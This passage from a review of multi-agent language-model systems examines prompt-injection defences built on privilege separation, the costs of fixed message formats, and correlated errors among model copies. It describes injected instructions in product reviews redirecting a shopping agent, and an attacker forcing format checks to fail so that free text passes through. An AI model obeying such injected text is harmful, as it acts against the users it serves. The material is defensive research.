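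Agents that exchange plain text are exposed to prompt injection. For example, a product review may contain an instruction to buy something else, and a shopping agent that reads it may obey the instruction or pass it on to another agent.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind OpenSSH's monitor to prompt injection. One agent reads the untrusted text but cannot act. It can send only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a fixed list to a second agent, which can act but never sees the text. For a shopping agent, the first agent turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. For a bug-fixing program, it sends the type of bug and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines.

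When the acting agent receives only a numeric score, an attacker can't use that score to pass it an instruction such as "buy the other one." Injected instructions failed every time in all three of Jacob and colleagues' test cases, as the design guarantees. But the score itself can still be wrong, because a fake review can earn a 10 and the acting agent will treat it as accurate. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading data from their guarantee.

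*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a less rigid design, in which one agent explores untrusted material and may send only short hints to a second agent, which acts. The limit on the hints sets the balance between usefulness and security. The design greatly reduced successful attacks in tests, but it has no formal guarantee.

### What fixed formats cost

A fixed message format can exclude information that the team needs. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each agent may report only the probability that the order is correct, both say 50% whatever they have seen, and the team learns nothing. If they report the connector types, the team can tell whether the order is correct. In a test of such matching problems, teams that exchanged probabilities got 44 of 60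 cases right, while teams that shared the facts got all 60.

The facts in this example would also fit into a fixed format, so the mistake was choosing the wrong fields. Designers can easily avoid this mistake when they know what the agents will need to tell each other, but it is much harder to avoid in open-ended work such as research.

Forcing a model to follow a format can also make its answers worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two ways of getting three models to produce JSON, a common format for structured data. Asking for JSON made little difference, but preventing the models from producing anything else reduced their accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 percentage points.

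A message in the right format can still be wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take customers' orders. The best and weakest models both followed the required format every time, but the best captured the order correctly 81.3% of the time and the weakest 2.0%.

Developers also have to decide how to handle messages that break the rules. In a pipeline described in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a small model produced faulty JSON 30–40% of the time, and the software passed the text on to the next agent anyway. An interface that accepts free text whenever the check fails doesn't protect against an attacker, who can make the check fail on purpose.

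### Ten agents that count as one and a half

Many teams consist of copies of one model with different instructions, so the shared model is a likely source of common-mode failures.

If $N$ agents' errors have the same variance and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is the same as for

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model bet on which of two answers was true. The correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, since $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/0.70$, or about 1.43. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent 70.2%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines error amplification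 as the team's error rate divided by a single agent's. Here it was about 1.09, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

Part of the correlation comes from training models to give the answers that people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. In another test, giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Pairs of agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

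Using different companies' models only partly prevents shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Shared errors also weaken review by another model. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it shared the mistake.

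It is less clear how much of this agreement comes from the models themselves. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any such measurement depends on how we expect independent models to behave and on which models and questions we choose. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so 33% may be too low a baseline. Knight and Leveson's student programmers also tended to fail on the same inputs, even though they had no shared training run.

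The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. When something unlikely happens, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so their errors would be highly correlated even if they were unbiased.

An error in shared information can lower a team's accuracy whatever models the team uses. Yu and colleagues gave the same error either to one agent or to every agent that read the shared input. Averaged over six kinds of team, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 points when they all did. Mixing models might not help much in the second case, because every model would read the same false text.
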